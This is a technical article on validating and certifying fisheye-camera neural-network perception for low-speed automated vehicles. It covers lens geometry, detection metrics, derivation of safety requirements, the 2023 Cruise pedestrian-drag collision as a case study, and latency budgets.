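# Validating and certifying fisheye-camera AI perception for automated driving

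## What a fisheye perception system is and what validating it means

A fisheye perception system is the part of an automated vehicle that detects nearby people and vehicles in images from very wide-angle cameras. It usually consists of four cameras, one on each side of the vehicle, and a neural network that processes their images. It is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and cover the roads, speeds, weather and light the ADS is designed for. Validating the perception system means gathering evidence that it finds road users reliably and early enough for the vehicle to drive safely within the ODD. For certification, that evidence must convince an outside assessor or a public authority.

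A small self-driving shuttle bus, for example, might travel city streets at up to 30 km/h with four fisheye cameras, each covering about 190 degrees horizontally in an image 1,280 pixels wide. At full speed the shuttle travels 8.3 m every second, so it would reach a pedestrian 13 m ahead in about 1.6 seconds and one 30 m ahead in about 3.6. Much of the validation work concerns how many pixels a pedestrian occupies and how the software interprets them.

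### From light to a driving decision

*Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving* (Ravi Kumar, Eising and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual layout of four cameras, with one on the front grille, one by the boot handle and one under each wing mirror, all placed to view the ground right beside the vehicle. Each camera has a 190-degree field of view and neighbouring optical axes are 90 degrees apart, so adjacent views overlap by up to 100 degrees, though the vehicle's own bodywork fills a good part of each image.

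Behind each lens, an image processor sets exposure and gain and turns raw sensor values into a picture. Manufacturers have traditionally tuned this step for the parking display on the dashboard. Low sun can saturate the front camera while the rear camera sits in the vehicle's shadow, and a stitched display looks better if the software evens out the brightness of all four images. Ravi Kumar and colleagues point out that this can hurt computer vision if it shares an image pipeline with the display. The image settings are therefore part of the system being assessed, because changing them gives the network different inputs from the ones in the test report.

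The next component is the detector, a neural network that outputs boxes, classes ("pedestrian", "car") and confidence scores for the objects in an image. Each box must then be converted to a position on the road. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes this conversion for a fisheye camera on a roadside pole. The software takes the bottom centre of each box and looks up where a ray through that pixel meets the ground, which it assumes to be flat. A tracker then matches each road position to the nearest existing track within 3 m, calculates speed from positions four frames apart, and carries a lost track forward at constant velocity for up to 10 seconds. Turkcan sets the detector's confidence threshold very low, at 0.1, to keep small and half-hidden road users, and leaves the later stages to filter out false detections.

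The system's error rate can therefore be higher or lower than the detector's. A tracker can follow a person through a frame in which the detector missed them, but it can also keep reporting a nonexistent object for ten seconds.

After tracking, fusion merges the lists from the four cameras, and from radar or lidar (a laser scanner) if the vehicle has them, so that one pedestrian in two images becomes one object. The overlap between cameras provides some redundancy, but less than people often assume. A pedestrian dead ahead of the shuttle lies 90 degrees off the axis of each side camera, in the last five degrees of its view, and Ravi Kumar and colleagues note that algorithms struggle to be accurate in that outer region. Turkcan's simulation of two-camera fusion gained 10 to 13 percentage points of sensitivity, but it multiplied the two cameras' chances of a miss as if they were independent,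 whereas two copies of one network will tend to miss the same person in a dark coat at dusk.

The planner uses the merged list to decide what the vehicle does. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour (yield, follow, stop) and computing a local path that avoids the obstacles perception has reported. The planner can't account for an obstacle that is missing from the list. The vehicle's controls then steer and brake along the planned path.

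### Why the near field needs fisheye lenses

The functions that rely on these cameras operate at low speed. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (Eising, Horgan and Yogamani, 2021) lists automated parking, traffic-jam assistance (up to about 60 km/h, or 40 km/h in some proposals) and low-speed emergency braking. It cites one study in which cars with a rear camera, parking assistance and automatic rear braking had 78% fewer reported collisions, although that figure reflects all three features combined. Pulling away from a stop is another such function, because a child standing against the bumper is outside the view of most forward sensors. *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that rings of ordinary cameras also leave blind spots near the vehicle.

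The geometry explains why an ordinary lens can't fill the gap. In a pinhole camera, light passes through a point and lands on a flat plane a distance f behind it. A ray at angle θ from the optical axis forms a right triangle with sides f and r, where r is the distance from the image centre, so

r = f tan θ.

At 90 degrees the ray runs parallel to the plane and never reaches it. Long before that, r grows absurdly large, and Ravi Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 60 degrees off axis. The simplest fisheye model, the equidistant one, replaces the tangent with the angle itself:

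r = f θ.

This formula still works at 90 degrees. The shuttle's camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 190 degrees, which gives about 6.7 pixels per degree, or f = 386 pixels per radian. With that f, the two formulas place a ray as follows.

| Angle off axis | Fisheye, pixels from centre | Pinhole, pixels from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 202 | 223 |
| 60° | 404 | 669 |
| 80° | 539 | 2,189 |
| 90° | 606 | no image |
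| 95° | 640 | no image |

Real lenses follow the equidistant formula only roughly. Turkcan fitted it to 42 checkerboard images from a lens with a field of view of about 198 degrees and got a typical error of 4.4 pixels, or a quarter of a degree for that camera. Many automotive systems use a polynomial in θ instead.

The wide view reduces angular resolution. An object of size s at distance d takes up about s/d radians, so a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 13 m spans 2.2 by 7.5 degrees, or about 15 by 50 pixels. At 30 m the same person spans about 6 by 22 pixels. The same 1,280 pixels would average nearly 11 per degree if spread over the 120 degrees of a typical long-range front camera.

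The network may receive even less than that. *FUSEye* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shrinks 1,280 by 966 images to 640 by 640 before feeding them to a detector, so the pedestrian at 30 m would be about 3 pixels wide and 15 tall. As part of the remedy, it runs the detector again on four overlapping crops, which makes everything about one and a half times larger but takes five passes through the network instead of one. The resolution at the network's input is therefore a more useful number to ask a supplier for than the camera's resolution.

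### Boxes around bent objects

An ordinary object detector marks each object with an upright rectangle. This works in pinhole images because straight lines in the world stay straight, and a standing person stays more or less upright. In a fisheye image, a straight line generally becomes an arc, and the direction an object leans depends on its position in the image. Eising and colleagues show a side-camera image in which one car appears rotated by almost 90 degrees relative to another. Upright rectangles therefore fit less well, and objects are also harder for the network to recognize. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image, on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Because a fisheye lens changes an object's apparent shape with its position, the network has to learn each distorted version separately.

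If the 15 by 50 pixel pedestrian leans by 20 degrees, the smallest upright box around it measures about 31 by 52 pixels, and the pedestrian fills 46% of it. The software takes the bottom centre of the box for the feet, but that point is about 9 pixels to the side of them, or roughly 0.3 m at a range of 13 m.

One could straighten the image first. By the tangent formula, a flat correction cannot hold a 190-degree view, and toward the edge it stretches each fisheye pixel over many output pixels (about 33 times along the radius at 80 degrees), causing blur and false detail. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) criticizes pinhole correction for the same reasons. Projecting onto the faces of a cube keeps more of the view but splits objects at the seams. The common compromise is a cylinder, which keeps upright things upright but loses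 the ground right beside the vehicle, and seeing that ground is a large part of the reason for fitting a fisheye lens.

The alternative is to leave the image alone and change the shape of the output. The standard measure of how well two shapes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together, which runs from 0 to 1. *Generalized Object Detection on Fisheye Cameras for Autonomous Driving* (Rashed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2020) fitted upright boxes, rotated boxes, ellipses, boxes with curved sides and polygons to the exact outlines of vehicles. *FisheyeDetNet* (Sistu and Yogamani, 2024) ran a similar comparison that included pedestrians. Its network is small enough for automotive chips and describes each object by its centre and 24 distances, one for every 15 degrees around it. The first two columns of numbers below give the best IoU each shape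 could reach with a perfect detector. The last two give average precision, measured against the true outlines. This detection score runs from 0 to 1 and drops with missed objects and false detections.

| Shape | Best possible IoU, vehicles (Rashed and colleagues) | Best possible IoU (Sistu and Yogamani) | Vehicle score (Sistu and Yogamani) | Pedestrian score (Sistu and Yogamani) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
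| Upright box | 0.514 | 0.552 | 0.513 | 0.315 |
| Curved box | 0.525 | not given | not given | not given |
| Rotated box | 0.539 | 0.643 | 0.523 | 0.319 |
| Ellipse | 0.555 | not given | 0.529 | 0.289 |
| 24-point polygon | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.316 |

The polygon fits objects best by a wide margin, and it raises FisheyeDetNet's score, averaged over the two classes, from 0.414 to 0.496. The whole gain comes from vehicles, while the pedestrian score stays the same. Sistu and Yogamani conclude that a better shape can solve many practical failures without a bigger network. That seems right for their parking example, where boxes and ellipses around two parked cars cover some of the free space between them and the polygon doesn't. But the upright-box detector scores 0.316 on pedestrians when the ground truth is also an upright box, practically the same as against the outlines, so its shape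 isn't what limits it there. One possible cause is input size, since the network takes images 544 pixels wide, in which a pedestrian at 13 m is about 6 pixels across.

Some of the vehicle gain also comes from what the detections are scored against. The same upright-box detections score 0.663 on vehicles against true boxes but 0.513 against true outlines, because even a perfect rectangle contains some background.

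The planner most needs the place where the object touches the road, and IoU barely reflects it. The curved box of Rashed and colleagues improves the best possible IoU by only about one point, yet in their example images its lower edge follows the contact with the ground closely, above all in the side cameras. Turkcan calculated the position error that upright boxes cause for a camera 3.66 m up a pole. Straight ahead at 10 m, the error was 0.25 m for a pedestrian and 0.72 m for a car. At 80 degrees off axis, it was 0.35 m for a pedestrian, 0.89 m for a cyclist and 2.5 m for a car. The 2.5 m error matters little for Turkcan's system, which only warns about cyclists and pedestrians, but it matters for a shuttle pulling out next to a moving car.

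A vehicle's cameras also sit lower than pole-mounted ones, which increases the position error. For a camera at height h, a small angular error δ (in radians) shifts the estimated position of a point on the road at horizontal distance d by about δ(d² + h²)/h. If the shuttle's front camera is 1 m above the road, a one-pixel error shifts the position by 0.44 m at 13 m and 2.3 m at 30 m. Ravi Kumar and colleagues say near-field work demands 10 cm precision, which a one-pixel error exceeds beyond about 6 m.

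Other researchers predict positions in three dimensions directly, without image boxes. *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* takes this approach, adapting two established designs to fisheye geometry. The evidence is still limited. According to *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups*, earlier fisheye detectors of this kind used only cameras and had results only on synthetic images.

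### Scoring a detector

Suppose the detector places a box of the right size on the pedestrian at 13 m, but 5 pixels too far to the right. The true and predicted boxes are both 15 by 50 pixels and overlap in a strip of 10 by 50, which is 500 of the 1,000 pixels they cover together. This gives an IoU of 0.5, just enough to count as correct in most benchmarks. At 30 m, where the box is 6 by 22 pixels, a shift of only 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.5.

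Now take four pedestrians and a detector that outputs five boxes, in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Matches a real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of output boxes that are right, here 3 of 5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 3 of 4. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases precision to 1 but reduces recall to 0.5. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each pedestrian found adds 0.25 to recall, which is multiplied by the precision at that point, so AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. The missed fourth pedestrian adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the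 classes, so if vehicles have an AP of 0.81, mAP is 0.75.

A detector with 1.00 on vehicles and 0.50 on pedestrians also has an mAP of 0.75, and nobody should put it on a shuttle.

This happens with real detectors. Su and colleagues tested YOLO26-x, a large recent model trained on ordinary photographs, on the right-mirror camera of WoodScape, a public fisheye dataset. Its mAP for cars, people and buses was 14.8%, with matches counted at an IoU of 0.5. Retraining the whole network on the other three cameras raised this to 31.6%, while a lighter method that leaves the network's main body unchanged reached 26.6%. On the stricter score that averages ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, however, the lighter method did slightly better for people, with 24.1% against 22.4%. Full retraining ranked higher overall because it did much better on cars, with 42.5% against 26.8%. The gap for people is small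 and was not tested with repeated full-data runs, so it is too weak a basis for calling the lighter method safer, but it does show that the composite score can rank two detectors in the wrong order for the class that matters most.

Scores from different test sets aren't comparable. Turkcan reports a strict mAP of 69.8% for a detector tested on ordinary photographs with artificial fisheye distortion. The fully retrained YOLO26-x scores 22.8% by the same formula on real fisheye images. These numbers don't show which detector is better, so a buyer who saw only the two percentages could be misled.

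Benchmarks score each image separately, but safety on the road depends on the encounter, meaning one meeting with one road user, which usually spans many video frames. The shuttle takes about two seconds to close from 30 m to 13 m, and its camera delivers dozens of frames in that time. A per-frame recall of 75% would be harmless if the misses fell at random, because the tracker would fill the gaps, but it would be lethal if the detector found the same three of four pedestrians in every frame and never found the fourth.

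### What can fail, and what counts as evidence

A hardware fault occurs when a physical part breaks or degrades, such as when an image sensor dies or a connector comes loose. Some faults are hard to notice. If wear tilts the shuttle's front camera by one degree, the picture still looks fine, but the software misplaces a pedestrian at 13 m by roughly 3 m.

A software error is a mistake in code or configuration. For example, in Turkcan's calibration, the lens's optical centre was 55 pixels from the middle of the frame. A programmer who assumed it was in the middle would have introduced a position error into every detection.

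Functional insufficiency means a shortfall in what the system can do even when every component works as designed. For example, the network may miss a person leaning at the edge of the image or one hidden by mud on the lens. Safety standards treat this separately from faults because there is no defect to repair, and a second identical computer would miss the same person. It is the main worry with a neural network because nobody wrote down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like that an assessor could check.

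There are also different kinds of evidence against such failures. A test shows what the system did in the cases tested. Across 24 scripted scenarios, Turkcan's warning system raised the alarm in 93.3% of the dangerous frames in which a warning could still help. Turkcan says the scenarios are not a statistical sample of real traffic, and the optimiser had also tuned the system's settings on them. The results therefore do not give a failure rate for a street, but they are useful for finding mistakes. They exposed one in which a cyclist swerves so late that the alarm comes at the moment of closest approach.

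A statistical bound is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the rate at which the system misses encounters, calculated from a sample of them. The calculation is easy, but the sample has to resemble the traffic, weather and light in which the shuttle will drive. If the sample includes no rainy evenings, the bound doesn't cover them, however large the sample is.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs no tester would think of. The set must be defined exactly, and nobody knows how to do that for "all pedestrians at dusk." Engineers can define a set such as "this image with every pixel up to 2% brighter or darker," and then try to prove that the detector still puts a box around the pedestrian in every version.

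## Setting the detection requirements

To set a usable detection requirement, the developer describes the ODD, lists the ways the vehicle could hurt someone there, rates them, and works back to what perception must deliver and how often it may fail. A requirement such as "The detector shall find 95% of pedestrians" is easy to test, but it doesn't specify which pedestrians the detector may miss.

### From the ODD to hazardous events

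An ODD description helps with this only if its entries state limits. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al.) describes the ODD of a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The entry for people assumes that everyone the system protects walks no faster than 1.6 m/s. That may hold for trained factory workers, but children run on city streets, so the shuttle's ODD needs a higher limit, say 3 m/s. This limit later determines how far to each side the cameras must search.

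The next step is to list hazardous events and rate them. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, regardless of how often the detector fails in it. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or anyone else at risk can still prevent the harm. The combination gives an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. The shuttle has no driver, so plausible ratings look like this:

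| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle misses a pedestrian in its path at 30 km/h | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Shuttle places a pedestrian too far away and brakes late | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Shuttle brakes hard for a phantom and standing passengers fall | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Shuttle pulls away with someone against the bumper | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

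These are judgments, and two competent teams could differ by a level. The letters govern only how carefully engineers must guard against faults. Functional insufficiencies fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which has no letter ratings. Under that standard, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries.

### How far ahead the shuttle must see

At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 4.2 m in the 0.5 s between capturing an image and braking fully (the next section breaks down this half second). Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a further v²/2a, or 6.9 m at 5 m/s². With a 2 m margin, the shuttle must detect the pedestrian from at least 13.1 m away.

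On a wet road, the brakes may slow the shuttle at only 3 m/s². Braking then takes 11.6 m, and the total rises to 17.7 m. If the team wrote its requirement for the dry road, the shuttle would start reacting at 13.1 m in the rain and hit the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. The team could instead keep the 13.1 m requirement and have the shuttle slow down to 24 km/h when the road is wet. The ODD and the detection requirement should therefore be set together, and reducing speed is often easier than increasing the detection distance.

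A pedestrian 17.7 m away occupies about 11 by 37 pixels in the shuttle's camera image, or roughly 5 by 25 if the software shrinks the image to 640 by 640 before detection. That is small, but detection may still be possible.

The front camera also has to detect people up to 6.4 m to either side of the shuttle's path. A child running at 3 m/s covers that distance in 2.1 s, the time the shuttle would take to travel 17.7 m without braking. At the factory walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 3.4 m.

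Position error is harder. If the software places a pedestrian too far away, the shuttle brakes late. If it places them too near, the shuttle brakes early, which is only a nuisance unless it happens often. The limit should therefore be tighter for overestimates of distance. Suppose the team allows a position error of 1 m, half of the 2 m margin. With the camera 1 m above the road, a one-pixel error at 17.7 m shifts the estimated position by 0.8 m, so the allowance covers little more than one pixel of error. If the shuttle's body pitches by one degree, the estimate can be about 8 m too far. Estimating distance only from where the pedestrian's feet meet the road is therefore unlikely to meet this requirement on real streets. Radar or lidar could supply the distance, or the shuttle could start braking earlier.

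### How many misses are tolerable

The permitted miss rate per encounter follows from a risk budget:

miss rate = (tolerable injuries per hour × share allotted to misses) / (encounters per hour × chance that a miss injures someone).

Suppose the operator tolerates two serious pedestrian injuries per million hours and allots one of these to missed pedestrians and the other to all other causes, such as planning errors and brake failures. Suppose also that the shuttle must brake for someone once per hour, and that only one miss in 100 ends in serious injury, because the detector usually still finds the person in time or the person steps aside. The permitted miss rate is then 1 in 10,000 encounters.

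These inputs are all illustrative assumptions. Under this budget, a fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would seriously injure about one pedestrian a year, and a city might well refuse to accept that. The chance that a miss injures someone is the least certain input. If it is 1 in 10, the requirement tightens to 1 in 100,000. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of a usual safety expectation, and states that current networks and their evaluation methods don't meet such expectations. At one encounter per hour, a 1% miss rate would mean one missed pedestrian every 100 hours.

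Kurzidem and colleagues say it is impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a learned component at the outset, and they revise theirs as testing exposes weaknesses. They are right that the first number will be wrong, but a team still has to write it down with its assumptions, so that an assessor can see which assumption changed when the requirement did.

The detection requirements vary around the vehicle because speed and direction do. The table assumes that the shuttle turns at 10 km/h, reverses at 5 km/h, and takes 3 s to pull out of a stop while a cyclist approaches from behind at 20 km/h. In that last case, the cyclist's speed determines the required detection range.

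| Sector and manoeuvre | Find people by | Largest position error | Missed encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, driving at 30 km/h | 17.7 m, and 6.4 m to each side of the path | 1 m too far, 0.3 m sideways | 1 in 10,000 |
| Side, turning | 4.7 m | 0.3 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rear, reversing | 3.0 m | 0.3 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rear quarter, pulling out | 17 m | 1 m too far | 1 in 10,000 |
| Against the bodywork, before moving off | contact to 2 m | none: occupied or clear | 1 in 100,000 |

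Each sector has to meet its limit separately. Otherwise a good front camera could offset a bad side camera in the total, leaving cyclists on that side at risk. The last row has a stricter limit because the detector can't correct a miss in time once the shuttle starts to roll. The limit is therefore based on the assumption that one miss in 10 there causes a serious injury.

An encounter counts as missed if the system hasn't reported the person by the stated distance. If someone only comes into view after that point, for example from behind a parked van, the time allowed for detection starts when enough of the body is visible. The team has to define "enough" before testing begins.

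### Why an average score is a poor requirement

Mean average precision summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but the shuttle runs at only one, where it must meet its limits on both misses and false detections. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, add that standard scores treat all errors alike. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course.

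Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 50 are in the shuttle's path and within its stopping distance. Detector A misses 10 of those 50 and no one else. Detector B misses 100 pedestrians, all far away on the pavement. A has higher recall (99% versus 90%), but it is more dangerous because the shuttle could hit the pedestrians A misses.

One remedy is to give more weight to the objects that matter most for safety. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) derives each object's weight from its distance, how close it will come to the vehicle, and how soon. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the resulting scores, including a safety-weighted recall, which is the weight of the objects found divided by the weight of all objects. If the 50 pedestrians in the path count fully and the other 950 count 5% each, A scores 90%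 and B scores 95%, which is the correct ranking. If the others count 20% each, A scores 96% and B scores 92%, which is the wrong ranking again. The choice of weights can therefore determine whether A or B ranks higher, and even a correctly weighted average can hide the fact that ten people in the road were missed.

*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids this problem by reporting recall separately for each level of collision risk, with objects that pose an imminent risk at the top level. This comes closest to a requirement because a team can set a minimum recall for the top level, and high recall at other levels can't offset a failure there.

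Researchers also disagree about how to decide which objects are dangerous. Distance alone is simple but ignores movement. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls an object safety-critical when it is closer than a calculated safe distance, much like the shuttle's 17.7 m, and also estimates how bad a collision would be. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, accounts for movement. But as *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out, measures of this kind assume that everyone keeps their present speed and heading, which pedestrians often don't. The alternative is to calculate everywhere a person could reach within a given time, which is safer but marks more people as critical. Time to collision also mostly picks out objects ahead, which is a limitation for a vehicle with cameras all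 round. *EPSM* (2025) therefore combines three measures so that vehicles behind also count.

Kaul and colleagues express each error as the effort it would take to avoid a collision. For a missed object moving at constant speed, their formula reduces to

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. The highest value of a while the object goes undetected is the score. If the shuttle first notices a standing pedestrian at 8 m, it needs 9.1 m/s², nearly twice what its brakes can deliver even on a dry road. At 17.7 m it would need 2.6 m/s². An engineer can compare these figures directly with the brakes, which makes the measure more useful than a score without units.

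Phantoms are scored separately, by multiplying the average braking demand by how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a nonexistent object stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 s. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the phantom's score was 7.2 m/s, most of the shuttle's top speed. A requirement that limited only hard braking would have allowed this phantom.

Across two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. This helps engineers decide which failures to look at first, but it doesn't show that most errors are harmless, because the calculation ignores lanes and traffic rules and no planner reacted to the errors. Kaul and colleagues say their measures can't replace tests in which the vehicle responds.

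A planner-based measure scores each detection by how much it changes the vehicle's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) reports that people with no special training agreed with such a measure significantly more often than with existing detection scores. This supports the measure but doesn't show that it predicts crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detection scores with how well a vehicle then drove. A planner-based measure correlated at 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but the scores based on mAP correlated more strongly.

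This is the best evidence in favour of mAP. It comes from one planner and a fairly crude driving score, but it suggests that a team choosing between two detectors early on can reasonably pick the one with the higher mAP. It doesn't justify using mAP as a safety requirement, because a correlation across detectors only indicates which one is likely to lead to better driving. An assessor has to know whether a particular detector misses more than 1 in 10,000 people in front of the bumper.

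None of these measures handles the position requirement well. IoU penalises a box that is too large as much as one that is too small, although the larger box should be much better for planning. *USC* (2022) instead measures how much of the true object the prediction covers, together with a ratio of distances. A slightly oversized box passes if it reaches the near side of a pedestrian, but a box that leaves out the leg nearest the vehicle fails.

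### People the requirements leave out

To keep the task manageable, Fraunhofer suggests limiting pedestrian detection to, for example, people between 50 and 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 m away and less than half hidden. Stating such limits is better than leaving them unsaid, but taken literally, these examples exclude a person lying in the road, a child against the bumper, and anyone whose legs are behind a parked car. The shuttle will encounter all of them, so someone has to write requirements for these cases or show that another part of the system handles them.

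People who have fallen are hard to detect because they appear so short in the image. At 13 m, a standing adult is about 50 pixels tall, while one lying down, whose body rises 30 cm from the ground, is about 9. A child crouching to 60 cm is about 18. Detectors also learn mostly from upright people, so the team should set a separate limit for each posture and test it separately. Otherwise, poor results on a few dozen fallen people will barely change an average that includes thousands of walkers.

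Partial occlusion affects position estimates as well as recall. Suppose a parked car hides the lowest 50 cm of a pedestrian 13 m away. The detector may draw an accurate box around the visible part, but the software treats the bottom of that box as the feet. If the camera is 1 m above the ground, the ray through that point reaches the ground at 26 m, so the system reports the pedestrian at twice the true distance. If the car hides everything below 1 m, the ray never reaches the ground. The position requirement therefore has to cover people whose feet are hidden, and the detector has to report when this happens.

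A person standing half a metre in front of the camera spans about 118 degrees from feet to head, distorted by the lens and probably cut off at the edge of the image. At this distance the system needs to detect that the space is occupied but doesn't need to produce a precise bounding box, so the last row of the sector table gives no position error.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, almost exactly the shuttle's 30 km/h. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 6 m with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and included a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing with California's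 utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The taxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Tracking became intermittent after the other car hit her, 2.9 s before the taxi did. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 s before the taxi hit her. It began to brake and steer 0.25 s before that impact because it had detected something in the space ahead.

At the moment of impact, the taxi's own body hid most of her from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg. The collision-response software used her last known position, which was wrong, and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to detect this because of an error in its map, so the taxi set off again.

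The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the taxi came to rest. Exponent found that the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them or her after contact. The failure was therefore in how the software interpreted the image. Her position misled it, and a better classifier alone might not have helped. The collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement.

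Sources disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided its first impact with her. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the other car hitting her. Yet Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 s before contact, with 6.55 m to go, would have prevented the impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, takes this as proof that the taxi had enough time. But she had only just landed in its lane, so braking then would have left no time to process an image. Koopman's case is stronger if the available time is measured from when the other car hit her. The taxi was then roughly 23 m short of the eventual point of contact, more than three times the distance it needed to stop. The redacted material may include a reason why it still could not have stopped in time, but Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the published numbers.

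The shuttle, with its slower reaction and gentler braking, would have hit her at about 24 km/h if it had first reacted when she was 6.55 m away. No range requirement prevents every such collision, so the requirements also have to cover what happens after one.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, which makes this a functional insufficiency. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the taxi's path, and was expected to cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles. Koopman cites employees who called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", which seems fair when it is described that narrowly. But exposure ratings depend heavily on how finely a team divides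 its scenarios. Exposure is very low for "a pedestrian thrown across from another car", but higher for "a person on the ground close to the vehicle", which also covers people who have fallen, drunk people and children looking for a ball.

Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move until it has located all nearby pedestrians, including any who might be underneath. If the shuttle loses track of someone within a few metres, it must therefore treat them as still there until it detects them elsewhere or confirms that the space is clear. Its cameras can't see beneath the floor, so after any contact it must stay still until a person has checked underneath. Testers can try this with a dummy lying half under the shuttle, with its legs visible to one side camera.

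## Setting and checking the time limits

For a safety function, "real-time" means that the delay from light reaching the sensor to full braking never exceeds a stated limit. A high frame rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a camera sends 30 frames a second to a detector that can process 25. If the software queues the surplus, the backlog grows by five frames every second, and after twelve seconds the detector is working on images two seconds old. It still delivers 25 results a second, but the shuttle has travelled 17 m since the camera captured the image being processed.

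### The shuttle's half second

The stopping distance of 17.7 m on a wet road assumes a delay of 0.5 s. The table breaks down this delay and shows the effect of choosing a slower network.

| Step | Planned, ms | Slower network, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and readout | 33 | 33 |
| Image processing | 17 | 17 |
| Inference (running the network) | 50 | 150 |
| Two further frames for confirmation | 67 | 200 |
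| Planning | 50 | 50 |
| Reserve | 83 | 83 |
| Brake command sent after | 300 | 533 |
| Brake build-up | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 733 |
| Distance travelled | 4.2 m | 6.1 m |

The shuttle brakes only after a detection appears in three frames, so that one false detection doesn't throw its passengers forward. At 30 frames a second, waiting for the two extra frames takes 67 ms. The slower network takes 150 ms per image and runs at 10 frames a second, which adds 100 ms of inference and 133 ms of waiting for confirmation. The shuttle travels another 1.9 m in those 233 ms. On a wet road, it would stop a few centimetres short of a pedestrian detected at 17.7 m, instead of 2 m short. To restore the margin, the operator would have to reduce the speed to about 28 km/h.

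A network that needs 150 ms per image can still run at 10 frames a second if the chip starts on the next image before it finishes the current one. A supplier therefore has to state both the delay and the frame rate.

The time budget starts at an exposure, but a child can step out just after one and not be captured until the next. This can add a delay of almost a full frame, which is 33 ms at 30 frames a second and 100 ms at 10. The reserve covers the delay at 30 frames a second but not at 10.

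### How to bound a delay

The worst-case execution time is the longest time a piece of software can take on given hardware. Static analysis calculates it from the program and the hardware design, without running the software. This works well if every operation takes a known number of clock cycles. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) built parts of a six-camera network as circuits on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can configure. One circuit, which enlarges an internal image, needs 688,023 cycles, or 3.44 ms at 200 MHz, regardless of the camera input. In operation, this step took about 20 ms, because the calculated bound covers only the arithmetic and the circuit also had to wait for data from memory. Que and colleagues could calculate bounds for only 11.6 ms of the roughly 1.3 s that the whole pipeline takes per frame.

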